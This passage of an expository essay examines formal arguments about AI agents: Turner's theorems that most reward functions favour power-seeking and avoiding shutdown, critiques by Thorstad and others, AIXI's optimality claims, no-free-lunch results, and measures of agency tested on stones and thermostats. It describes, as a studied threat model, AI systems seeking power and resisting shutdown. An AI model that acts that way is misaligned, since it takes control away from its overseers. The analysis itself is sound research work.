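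Small details of the environment can matter as much as the utility function. Suppose the cellar has a red lamp and a green one, and all the robot can do there is press buttons that each briefly light one of them. If the robot's utility depends on everything it sees, it can see 1,024 sequences in the cellar, and the share of utility functions that favor right falls from 99.9 percent to one half.

### One cellar or two

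Even when only the final outcome matters, someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose the robot can settle in the cellar facing either the wall or the stairs. If these are separate outcomes, there are two on each side, and going right is best in half of the relabelings. If the robot can also face the window, three of the five outcomes are on the left, and most relabelings favor the cellar. The theorem holds under both descriptions, but its conclusion about the robot's first step changes.

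In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) turns this into an objection to the argument about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move among freely but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. The defender could instead reply that an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting the next. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If many similar states can deserve the same weight as one, the number of states doesn't show what an agent is likely to do.

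Turner's later work partly addresses this problem by letting rewards depend only on certain features of a state. In one of his examples, two final positions lie to the left and three to the right. If every position has a different value, the best one is on the right in 3/5 of the relabelings. Both positions on the left are marked with a triangle, while those on the right are marked with either a circle or a star. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are three outcomes, and the best one is on the right in 2/3 of the relabelings.

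Defining reward over features can also remove the majority altogether. Suppose going right adds an apple and a banana to a store, going left removes one of each, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two kinds of fruit. Whichever fruit gets the larger weight, a robot with weights of 1 and 2 goes right, and one with weights of −1 and −2 goes left. Swapping the weights never changes the robot's direction, so whether most reward functions favor going right depends on how often designers choose positive weights.

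As at the fruit stand, a theorist therefore has to fix the list of outcomes before seeing the robot move.

### Choosers that don't maximize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't maximize utility. The next table applies several of the paper's decision rules to the three rooms and shows how many of the six relabelings make each direction more likely.

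| Decision rule | Right more likely | Equally likely | Left more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the room with the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the room with the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among rooms worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose any room at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the cellar | 0 | 0 | 6 |

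An agent that seeks the worst room goes right as often as one that seeks the best. A robot that picks one of the three rooms at random and walks to it does too, since it goes right two times in three. The tendency to go right therefore comes from the number of rooms on each side and doesn't require good judgment or even preferences. A robot that tosses a coin at the junction doesn't have the tendency, because it chooses between directions instead of rooms.

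Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from left to right if permuting its settings can turn every case where left is more likely into one where right is. The settings are usually a utility function, but they can be anything. One of their examples is a device that goes left if its dial is at 1 and right if it is at 2 to 6. The device has no goals, but it goes right on most settings. Only the last rule in the table fails the condition, because that robot stays in the cellar whatever its values are.

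A stone that rolls right whatever anyone does also satisfies the definition, because it never goes left and so there are no cases to turn around. The definition excludes a stone that always rolls left, though neither stone responds to anything.

The general theorem's conclusion adds little to its hypothesis. If every setting that favors left has *n* counterparts of its own that favor right, then at least *n* times as many settings favor right. The substantive part is the proof that particular decision rules meet this condition. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if the options on the right include *n* relabeled copies of those on the left. Their result also confirmed an earlier conjecture by Turner and colleagues that having 500 times as many options on one side would produce a majority of at least 500 to 1.

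An experiment from the 1990s shows a similar effect in chess. The computer scientists Don Beal and Martin Smith had a chess program score positions at random, then played versions that looked different numbers of moves ahead against each other. The versions that looked further ahead won more often. A likely reason is that a move that leaves more replies open leads to more scored positions, so the best of them tends to have a higher score. The program therefore tended to keep its pieces mobile, which usually helps in chess. The counting argument applies directly here because the scores were random.

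The learning algorithms in use when Turner and Tadepalli wrote didn't always meet their condition. The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has far more possible screens outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions over final screens favor leaving. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the room under any of the reward functions they considered. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and therefore to show stronger tendencies to keep options open. Researchers could test this by training agents on permuted rewards and recording where they go.

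### Goals that come from training

Designers don't draw an AI system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues conceded that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner later acknowledged that most relabelings of a realistic objective are implausible. For example, a program that plays football gets points for touchdowns, and nobody would scramble the rewards so that it earned points for one arbitrary arrangement of players and lost them for a nearly identical one.

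Thorstad objects that relabelings of an agent's values are little evidence of what the agent will do, because it acts on the values it actually has. The relabelings would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the relabelings of these values give a crime the highest value. Listing more crimes would raise that share without making him more likely to commit one.

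Suppose designers want the robot to prefer the cellar, and training succeeds nine times in ten. When it fails, the robot gets one of the six utility functions at random. Overall, the robot goes right with probability 0.1 × 2/3, or about 7 percent. With 999 rooms upstairs instead of two, the probability rises to just under 10 percent, and adding more rooms can never raise it to 10 percent. Counting utility functions can help predict where failed robots go, but not how often training fails. And it won't predict where they go if, for example, most of them never leave the junction.

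Thorstad expects capable systems to learn human values well enough to prefer their own shutdown to disempowering humanity. As part of his case, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused. But an answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act when given the means, and it is little evidence about systems trained in other ways.

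Turner himself has doubts about applying the theorems to trained systems. According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, a reward function doesn't necessarily describe the goal of an agent trained on it. Rewards change the agent during training, and the resulting agent may not pursue reward at all. By 2023 he considered his conclusions about histories mathematically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also regretted defending the study of optimal policies, though he thought the theorems might still be informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses for planning.

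Recent philosophical work also separates the usefulness of power from its pursuit. Thorstad notes that although money would help with many of his goals, it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds some tendency to preserve options but argues that disempowering humans might close some off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But it concludes that in many situations no option gives an agent more power than another, in any suitable sense of power, so the idea doesn't help predict what the agent will do. It argues that such predictions are more likely to work for agents with a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

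The house suggests one reason. If a staircase led from the landing down to the cellar, and the robot lost no utility by taking it, the robot could go right and still settle in any of the three rooms. Going right would then be optimal for all six utility functions. We could conclude this without counting relabelings or deciding how likely each one is. Dividing the cellar into two outcomes would not change the result, because the robot could reach both from the landing. The prediction would still fail for a robot that cares how it got to the cellar.

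## The claim that an agent is optimal across all environments

Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. Theories of general intelligence also vary the environment, because an intelligent agent should do well in places its designers never thought of. The best-known of these theories concerns AIXI, an idealized agent introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can simulate. In each one, the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI starts by giving each environment ν the weight 2^(−*K*(ν)), where *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program that simulates ν (its complexity in Ruffini's sense), so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. It updates the weights as observations arrive and always takes the action with the highest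 expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Since *K* is uncomputable, no computer can run AIXI exactly.

Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof takes a few lines. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average of rewards across all environments than AIXI, but AIXI has the highest by definition. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. Recent papers such as *Quantum AIXI* (2025) and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still list it among AIXI's properties.

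### An environment that favors each policy

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal is therefore correct, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action.

Two environments with opposite rewards show why no agent can be optimal in every environment. Suppose an agent faces two buttons. In the first environment, pressing left at the first step earns a reward of 1 at every step, and pressing right earns 0 forever. The second environment is the same with the buttons swapped.

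| First step | Average reward if left pays | Average reward if right pays |
|---|---|---|
| Press left, like a rock resting on the button | 1 | 0 |
| Press right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Press left nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two averages always add up to 1, so a policy can gain in one environment only by losing as much in the other.

For any policy and any rival that acts differently at some point, the general proof constructs an environment in which the policy does better. Suppose a chess program always resigns on its first move, and a rival program plays well. The rival does better at ordinary chess, but it does worse in a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever for resigning on the first move and 0 forever for any other move. If the two policies instead act alike for 20 steps and then differ, the environment first supplies the observations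 and rewards that led them to that point. It then gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's next action and 0 forever for any other. A program for this environment has to store only 20 steps and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy isn't.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extended the proof to policies that choose at random. If a policy and its rival differ, after some history the policy takes some action with a higher probability than the rival, and the proof uses an environment that rewards that action. For example, a coin tosser presses right half the time and a rock resting on the left button never does, so the coin tosser does better in an environment that rewards pressing right, and the rock cannot dominate it.

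These environments are as contrived as Shah's utility functions, but Pareto optimality does not depend on how plausible an environment is. If an agent does better than a rival in even one contrived environment, the rival cannot Pareto-dominate it. The proof uses only very simple environments, so the result also holds for much smaller classes that include them.

### Scores that depend on the choice of machine

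A measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) does take plausibility into account. It defines the intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) *V*(π, ν),

where *V*(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward in environment ν and the sum runs over all computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents this score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper limit. AIXI's top score follows directly from the definitions, because AIXI is the policy that maximizes the sum.

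The score can still distinguish between other policies, but only once a universal machine has been chosen, meaning an abstract computer that can run any program. This is like choosing a programming language. The same program can describe a different environment on another machine, so an environment's shortest program and its weight can depend on the choice.

Leike and Hutter use this freedom to make AIXI imitate any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. They add an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual weighted mixture of environments while the agent presses left, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it presses right. Suppose the machine gives this environment 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, and AIXI expects an average reward of 0.3 from pressing left. The most it can expect from pressing right is 1/101, or about 0.01, so it presses left. While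 it presses left, the added environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so nothing AIXI sees can change the 100-to-1 ratio, and it keeps pressing left even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every time.

Intelligence scores are just as sensitive to the choice of machine. Suppose a machine gives 99 percent of the weight to an environment where the reward is 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one the original AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. On this machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable policy and any margin, however small, there is a machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. This holds even for a policy that does nothing.

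The usual reply to such worries is that changing machines changes *K* by at most a constant, the length in bits of a program that translates between them. This reply works for prediction because a predictor sees each correct bit of the sequence whatever it guessed. Wrong hypotheses therefore keep losing weight, and a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors.

An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes, and one bad action can cause it to lose all later reward. In the example with the left button, the new machine can imitate the original one with a translation program of at most seven bits, yet the change keeps AIXI pressing the left button forever. The constant also affects agents' scores. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a *K* of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, so a constant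 of 100 bits could change the weights of all these environments.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change how agents compare, but reported that natural choices made little difference for simple agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tested agents on random programs from one simple machine, and the agents the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher. The researchers tried only this machine and minor modifications of it. Nobody has a precise definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translation programs to and from a reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

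*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence could be useful. For example, one could measure chess intelligence with a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. The paper also recommends machines that treat rewards and punishments symmetrically, so that every environment has an equally weighted twin with the signs of its rewards reversed. An agent that always repeats one action gains in one environment exactly what it loses in its twin, so it scores 0. This symmetry condition, which the original measure lacks, separates the rock from agents that respond to rewards.

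### Averaging over every relabeling

On another of Leike and Hutter's machines, all policies tie. Suppose an agent lives for ten steps and has two buttons. Every program on this machine begins with ten extra bits, one for each step, that determine whether the buttons are swapped. All 1,024 patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent has the same expected reward whichever buttons it presses.

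Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. A search method looks for the best point in a finite space by checking one point at a time, without repeating any. Averaged over all possible ways to assign values to the points, every method performs equally well, including random search and a method that moves away from good values.

Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley sharpened this result in 2001. As Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, if all problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that relabeling the points of any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set.

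For example, suppose one of four boxes contains a coin. The four possible positions form a closed set, because relabeling the boxes only moves the coin to another of the four. If each position is equally likely, every method takes 2.5 tries on average, since finding one box empty reveals nothing about which of the others has the coin. Now suppose the coin is never in the fourth box. The three remaining positions do not form a closed set, and methods no longer tie. Opening the fourth box last takes 2 tries on average, and opening it first takes 3.

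Few sets meet the condition. There are 16 ways to put a 0 or a 1 in each of four boxes, and these arrangements form 65,535 non-empty sets. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 31 of those sets are closed. Practical problems often have structure that relabeling would destroy. On a map of a smooth landscape, neighboring points have similar heights, but shuffling the points would put peaks next to valleys. Benchmarks can break the condition too. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) studies when the theorem's average stops reflecting benchmark results.

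One way to break the tie is to use AIXI's preference for short programs. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that some search methods then do better than others if the search space is large enough. With a million boxes, "the coin is in the first box" has a short description, while most positions take about 20 bits to specify.

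But the advantage is limited, because the average number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of boxes, whatever the method. Problems with a single coin among *N* boxes are fairly simple, so together they have at least a fixed share *c* of the weight, however large *N* is. When the coin is equally likely to be in any box, finding it takes (*N* + 1)/2 tries on average. The overall average is therefore at least *c*(*N* + 1)/2. Everitt and colleagues note that *c* may be tiny, which allows for large differences between methods in practice.

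### Excluding traps

A theorist can also give content to a claim of optimality by narrowing the class of environments. Suppose the class contains only slot machines with two levers, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed probability. The random policy is no longer Pareto optimal. A better policy picks its first lever at random, stays with a lever after it pays, and switches after it doesn't. If the levers pay 70 and 30 percent of the time, this policy earns an average of 0.58 per play from the second play onward, compared with 0.5 for the random policy. It never does worse than the random policy on any machine in the class. A rock that always holds down the left lever is still Pareto optimal, because no policy beats it on a machine where only the left lever pays.

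Hutter proved a stronger result for environments where the agent always sees the full state and keeps returning to every state whatever it does. If an agent like AIXI considers only environments of this kind, and looks further ahead as time passes, its expected reward approaches the best possible. The rock doesn't meet this standard, because it never switches away from a bad lever.

The drawback is that the theorem no longer applies to any environment where a mistake can be irreversible, such as a robot falling down a shaft. Leike adds that the agent has to keep looking further ahead, because with a fixed horizon a bad choice of weights can still keep it pulling the same lever.

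### Limits on regret

An agent's regret after *m* steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for its environment minus the agent's own. The table shows the regret of four policies after 1,000 plays on two slot machines.

| Policy | Left pays 70%, right 30% | Left pays 30%, right 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 0 | 400 |
| Choose at random | 200 | 200 |
| Stay after a payout, otherwise switch | 120 | 120 |
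| Try each lever 50 times, then keep the better one | 20 | 20 |

A claim that an agent's regret is at most 50 on both machines excludes the first three policies, and a short experiment could refute it. A common weaker requirement is that regret be sublinear, so that the average regret per step approaches zero. This excludes even the last policy, because it has a tiny chance of keeping the worse lever forever. Under any policy, the worst-case regret on machines with *k* levers grows at least in proportion to √(*km*).

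No policy achieves sublinear regret in every computable environment. In the two environments whose best first moves are opposite, pressing either button leads to a regret of *m* in one of them, and tossing a coin leads to a regret of *m*/2 in both. Sublinear regret becomes achievable if the environment lets an agent recover most of the value it could have had, however badly it has acted so far. A limit on regret, like the limit on failures in the world-model theorem, is therefore informative only alongside assumptions about the environment.

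### Optimality in the long run

A third option is to keep all computable environments but judge only an agent's eventual behavior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two versions. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent approaches the best possible performance from its current situation, in every environment in the class. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent does so only on average over time, so it may keep making mistakes if they become rare enough.

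Both versions exclude the rock and the random policy, because neither can learn which lever of a slot machine is better. Laurent Orseau proved that they also exclude AIXI. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other leads to a long stretch without reward. After enough unrewarded attempts, AIXI calculates that trying the second button again isn't worth the lost reward. If that button later starts to lead to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI never tries it again and misses half the available reward.

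Some agents that explore more than AIXI meet such standards. Leike proves that the expected shortfall approaches zero for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) achieves strong asymptotic optimality with an agent that looks only a limited distance ahead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that an agent called AIQI, which predicts its future rewards without modeling the environment, can eventually stay within any chosen margin of the optimum.

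These guarantees allow any behavior for a finite time. An agent could press buttons at random for a thousand years and still qualify, so no record of its behavior could refute the claim. The 2019 paper adds that no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. The strong version therefore excludes all four test systems, but it also excludes every agent that could run on a computer.

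The standard also gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. In the two environments with opposite first moves, an agent that presses the wrong button gets 0 forever, but it then counts as optimal because no action can earn more. To meet the standard, an agent even has to try dangerous actions, because one of them might lead to a higher reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that where destruction is repeatedly possible, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will end up destroyed or incapacitated. The paper proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and still has formal performance guarantees. This is safer only if the mentor knows which actions are safe to try.

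## Measures of agency applied to stones, thermostats and random behavior

Theorems about optimal agents assume that the system is an agent. Several researchers have tried to define agency or measure how much of it a system has, and many of them tested their definitions on a stone or a thermostat.

### Dennett's thermostat and chess computer

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways people predict what things will do. A cook who leaves a pot on the burner relies on physics. Someone who sets an alarm clock usually knows nothing about its physics and assumes that it works as its maker intended. People can also treat a thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett calls this third method the intentional stance, and he holds that anything whose behavior it predicts reliably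 and in detail really is a believer.

Dennett's method of predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it works well for a chess computer. An opponent can predict that the computer won't take a knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook, while hardly anyone could predict this from the currents in its chips. Dennett also applies the method to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough, and to lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting to find the best way to the ground.

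Dennett saw that this criterion could count everything as an agent. He noted that a lectern behaves just like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because everyone could already correctly predict that it will stay put without mentioning beliefs, so the intentional stance adds no predictive power. The same objection would apply to the doorstop with its single unchanging belief. But how much the stance adds depends on what the observer already knows, as it does for people who predict their laptops' behavior by imagining that the laptops want something.

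### Goals and mechanisms as rival descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their observer has two kinds of description for a system. A device description specifies directly how the system responds to its inputs. An agent description specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. Let *M*_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the device descriptions, and *M*_g the same average over the agent descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

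*P*(agent | actions) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

The averages can give more weight to shorter descriptions, as AIXI's weights do. If a goal and a mechanism predict the actions equally well but the goal takes three fewer bits to describe, the goal is eight times as probable.

A falling stone is a device rather than an agent, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the set value" and "keep the temperature close to the set value" are about equally simple descriptions.

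The third case is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching through future moves. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that a goal can be the better description even when a system is purely reactive. A lookup table with the same moves would get the same result, because the formula uses only observed behavior.

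The short description is useful only to an observer who can work out good Go moves. If computing time is ignored, any agent also has a fairly short device description, a program containing a general planner and the agent's goal. The planner adds the same number of bits for every agent, so the advantage of agent descriptions can never exceed that number. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. The result then depends partly on how the observer counts computing time.

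The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible tables of responses. Described as an agent, its goal was to reach one of the four balloons. Both descriptions allowed for errors. The next table shows the surprise, which is again minus the logarithm of the probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

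| Behavior | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

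For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The triangle that switches goals looks like an agent only if the observer allows goals to change along the way. With a single fixed goal, the surprise rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the same movements look like those of a device.

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the descriptions the observer has thought of, so the random triangle's 0.92 probability of being a device doesn't mean that a mechanism predicts it well. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step yields a surprise of 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is lower than both figures in the table. If the observer had included this as a third description with the same initial odds, it would be about 20 times as probable as the device.

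### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so the method could mistake it for an agent. The method also struggles with a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision, because the system's mechanical description is already so short that a goal can't shorten it.

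"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right square nine times in ten and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips in the opposite direction. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, an agent would switch to going left. A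 wind-up mouse that always goes right would not switch, even though it behaved perfectly before the change, and neither would a mouse that picks its direction at random.

A thermostat fails the same test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they say an AI policy that no longer changes after training is generally not an agent, but the training process is. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

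Including the process that produced an object also makes some stones pass the test. Suppose a plumber had cut the rock to fit the pipe. The plumber would have cut a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together would pass. The rock alone would still fail, so anyone who wants to call an object an agent has to decide how much of its history to include.

A lookup table that lists one action for each temperature reading fails, like the thermostat. A table that lists an action for every history can pass, because it can have an entry that leaves the heater off if the room got colder the last three times it was on. If an experimenter altered the heater so that it cooled the room, this table would adapt. Observers might disagree about whether its policy had changed or it had followed a single policy all along, so they would have to agree on which changes count as changes of policy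 before they could apply the definition.

### Goals as predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the method in *Discovering Agents* requires a modeler to label some variables as mechanisms but gives no rule for choosing them. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with such labels but not in an equivalent model without them.

Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), needs no such labels. It compares two ways of predicting a system's choices: assuming that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence, and assuming that it chooses at random. For a policy π and a utility function *U*,

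MEG(π) = max over *q* of E[Σ (ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*k*))],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions, *k* is the number of actions available at each one, and E is the average over what the system actually does under π. The policies *q* are the observer's possible predictions. Each of them reaches some level of expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this means choosing each action with odds proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If β is 0, the choice is random, and the higher β is, the more consistently *q* picks the best action.

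Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction also gives an 80 percent probability to going toward the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling every utility doesn't affect the scores, because halving β gives the same predictions.

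The thermostat example works like the mouse example. Suppose a room is cold half the time and warm half the time. The room becomes comfortable if the heater runs when it is cold or stays off when it is warm. Otherwise, it is uncomfortable. The table shows how five policies score, depending on which variables the utility function can include.

| Policy | Comfort only | Heater on or off only | Temperature and heater together |
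|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold, like a thermostat | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Heat when warm | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always heat | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Never heat, like a stone | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin tosser scores 0 in every column, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a random policy always does. This gives the measure an advantage over the claim that everything maximizes a utility function, because a random policy satisfies that claim. They also prove that no system scores above 0 for a goal it can't influence, such as a stone's supposed goal of making it rain.

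In the last column, however, every deterministic policy gets the top score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend leaving a system's actions out of the goal. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would not be very informative.

A lookup table with the entries "cold: heat" and "warm: don't heat" follows the first policy, so it gets the same scores. The badly wired unit in the second row also scores 0.69 for comfort, because a policy that reliably makes things worse is as predictable as one that reliably makes them better. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score.

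A small experiment measured the best policies in a simulated world where the agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When the region was one square, the policy scored 37.8 for the goal of reaching it. When the region was four squares long, the score was 18.9, because many more policies do well at an easy task. But when the score was based on whichever utility function over locations best predicted the policy, it stayed between 32 and 36. The policy headed for the nearest squares of the larger region, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the actual goal of reaching any part of the region.

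The total also grows with the number of decisions. A chess program that chooses among about 30 moves 40 times in a game can score at most 40 × ln 30, or about 136. A thermostat that makes 200 perfect decisions scores 200 × ln 2, or about 139. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the amount of evidence for a goal. A thermostat can provide a lot of that evidence by making many simple decisions, so the score doesn't measure how sophisticated an agent is.

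### Agency relative to a frame

All these definitions leave something for the observer to choose, such as the list of goals, the variables or how much of an object's history to include. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition can avoid this. They start from four conditions for agency from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to reach that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a reference frame, their name for the observer's combined choices.

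The examples for the third condition include a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One can describe it as having that goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Similarly, under the fourth condition, a fixed rule that links each input to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

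Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. Frame dependence alone doesn't imply this. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the train or from the track, but once that choice is made, the speed is a fact about the passenger. Physicists also have a rule for converting one speed into the other, while Abel and colleagues have no corresponding rule for agency. They present their argument as philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and principles for choosing one, to future work. Until that work is done, anyone who calls a system an agent has to fix the frame in advance.

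### Thermostats as as-if agents

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask whether a system behaves as if it had certain goals and beliefs, and set aside the question of which systems are true agents. Some researchers count thermostats as agents, while others insist that thermostats only resemble agents. McGregor and colleagues think thermostats are worth studying in either case, because a theory should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent.

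In this framework, an observer attributes to a system a belief about which environment it is in and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximizes the chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The attributed environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

Every system then has at least one permissible attribution. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some attribution exactly when it is deterministic, so this stricter test excludes only policies that randomize, as it did for utility functions. An observer can always attribute to a deterministic system the belief that a single deviation would make success impossible. Orseau and colleagues' method could still distinguish the triangles because it allowed only four goals. McGregor and colleagues regard their result as a challenge for anyone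 who hopes to recognize agents by their behavior, and acknowledge that their framework cannot yet distinguish natural attributions from contrived ones.

The attributed beliefs can also differ from what a sensible person would believe. Suppose a robot has to get a parcel onto a dark balcony and can't see whether its throw succeeded. Nine throws in ten land on the balcony, and the rest land in a hedge. Its best next move is to search the hedge, because what it does next matters only if the throw failed. An observer who infers beliefs from behavior can therefore attribute to the robot the belief that the throw failed, although it probably succeeded. McGregor and colleagues prove that attributed beliefs can always be updated consistently by assuming at each step that success hasn't happened yet.

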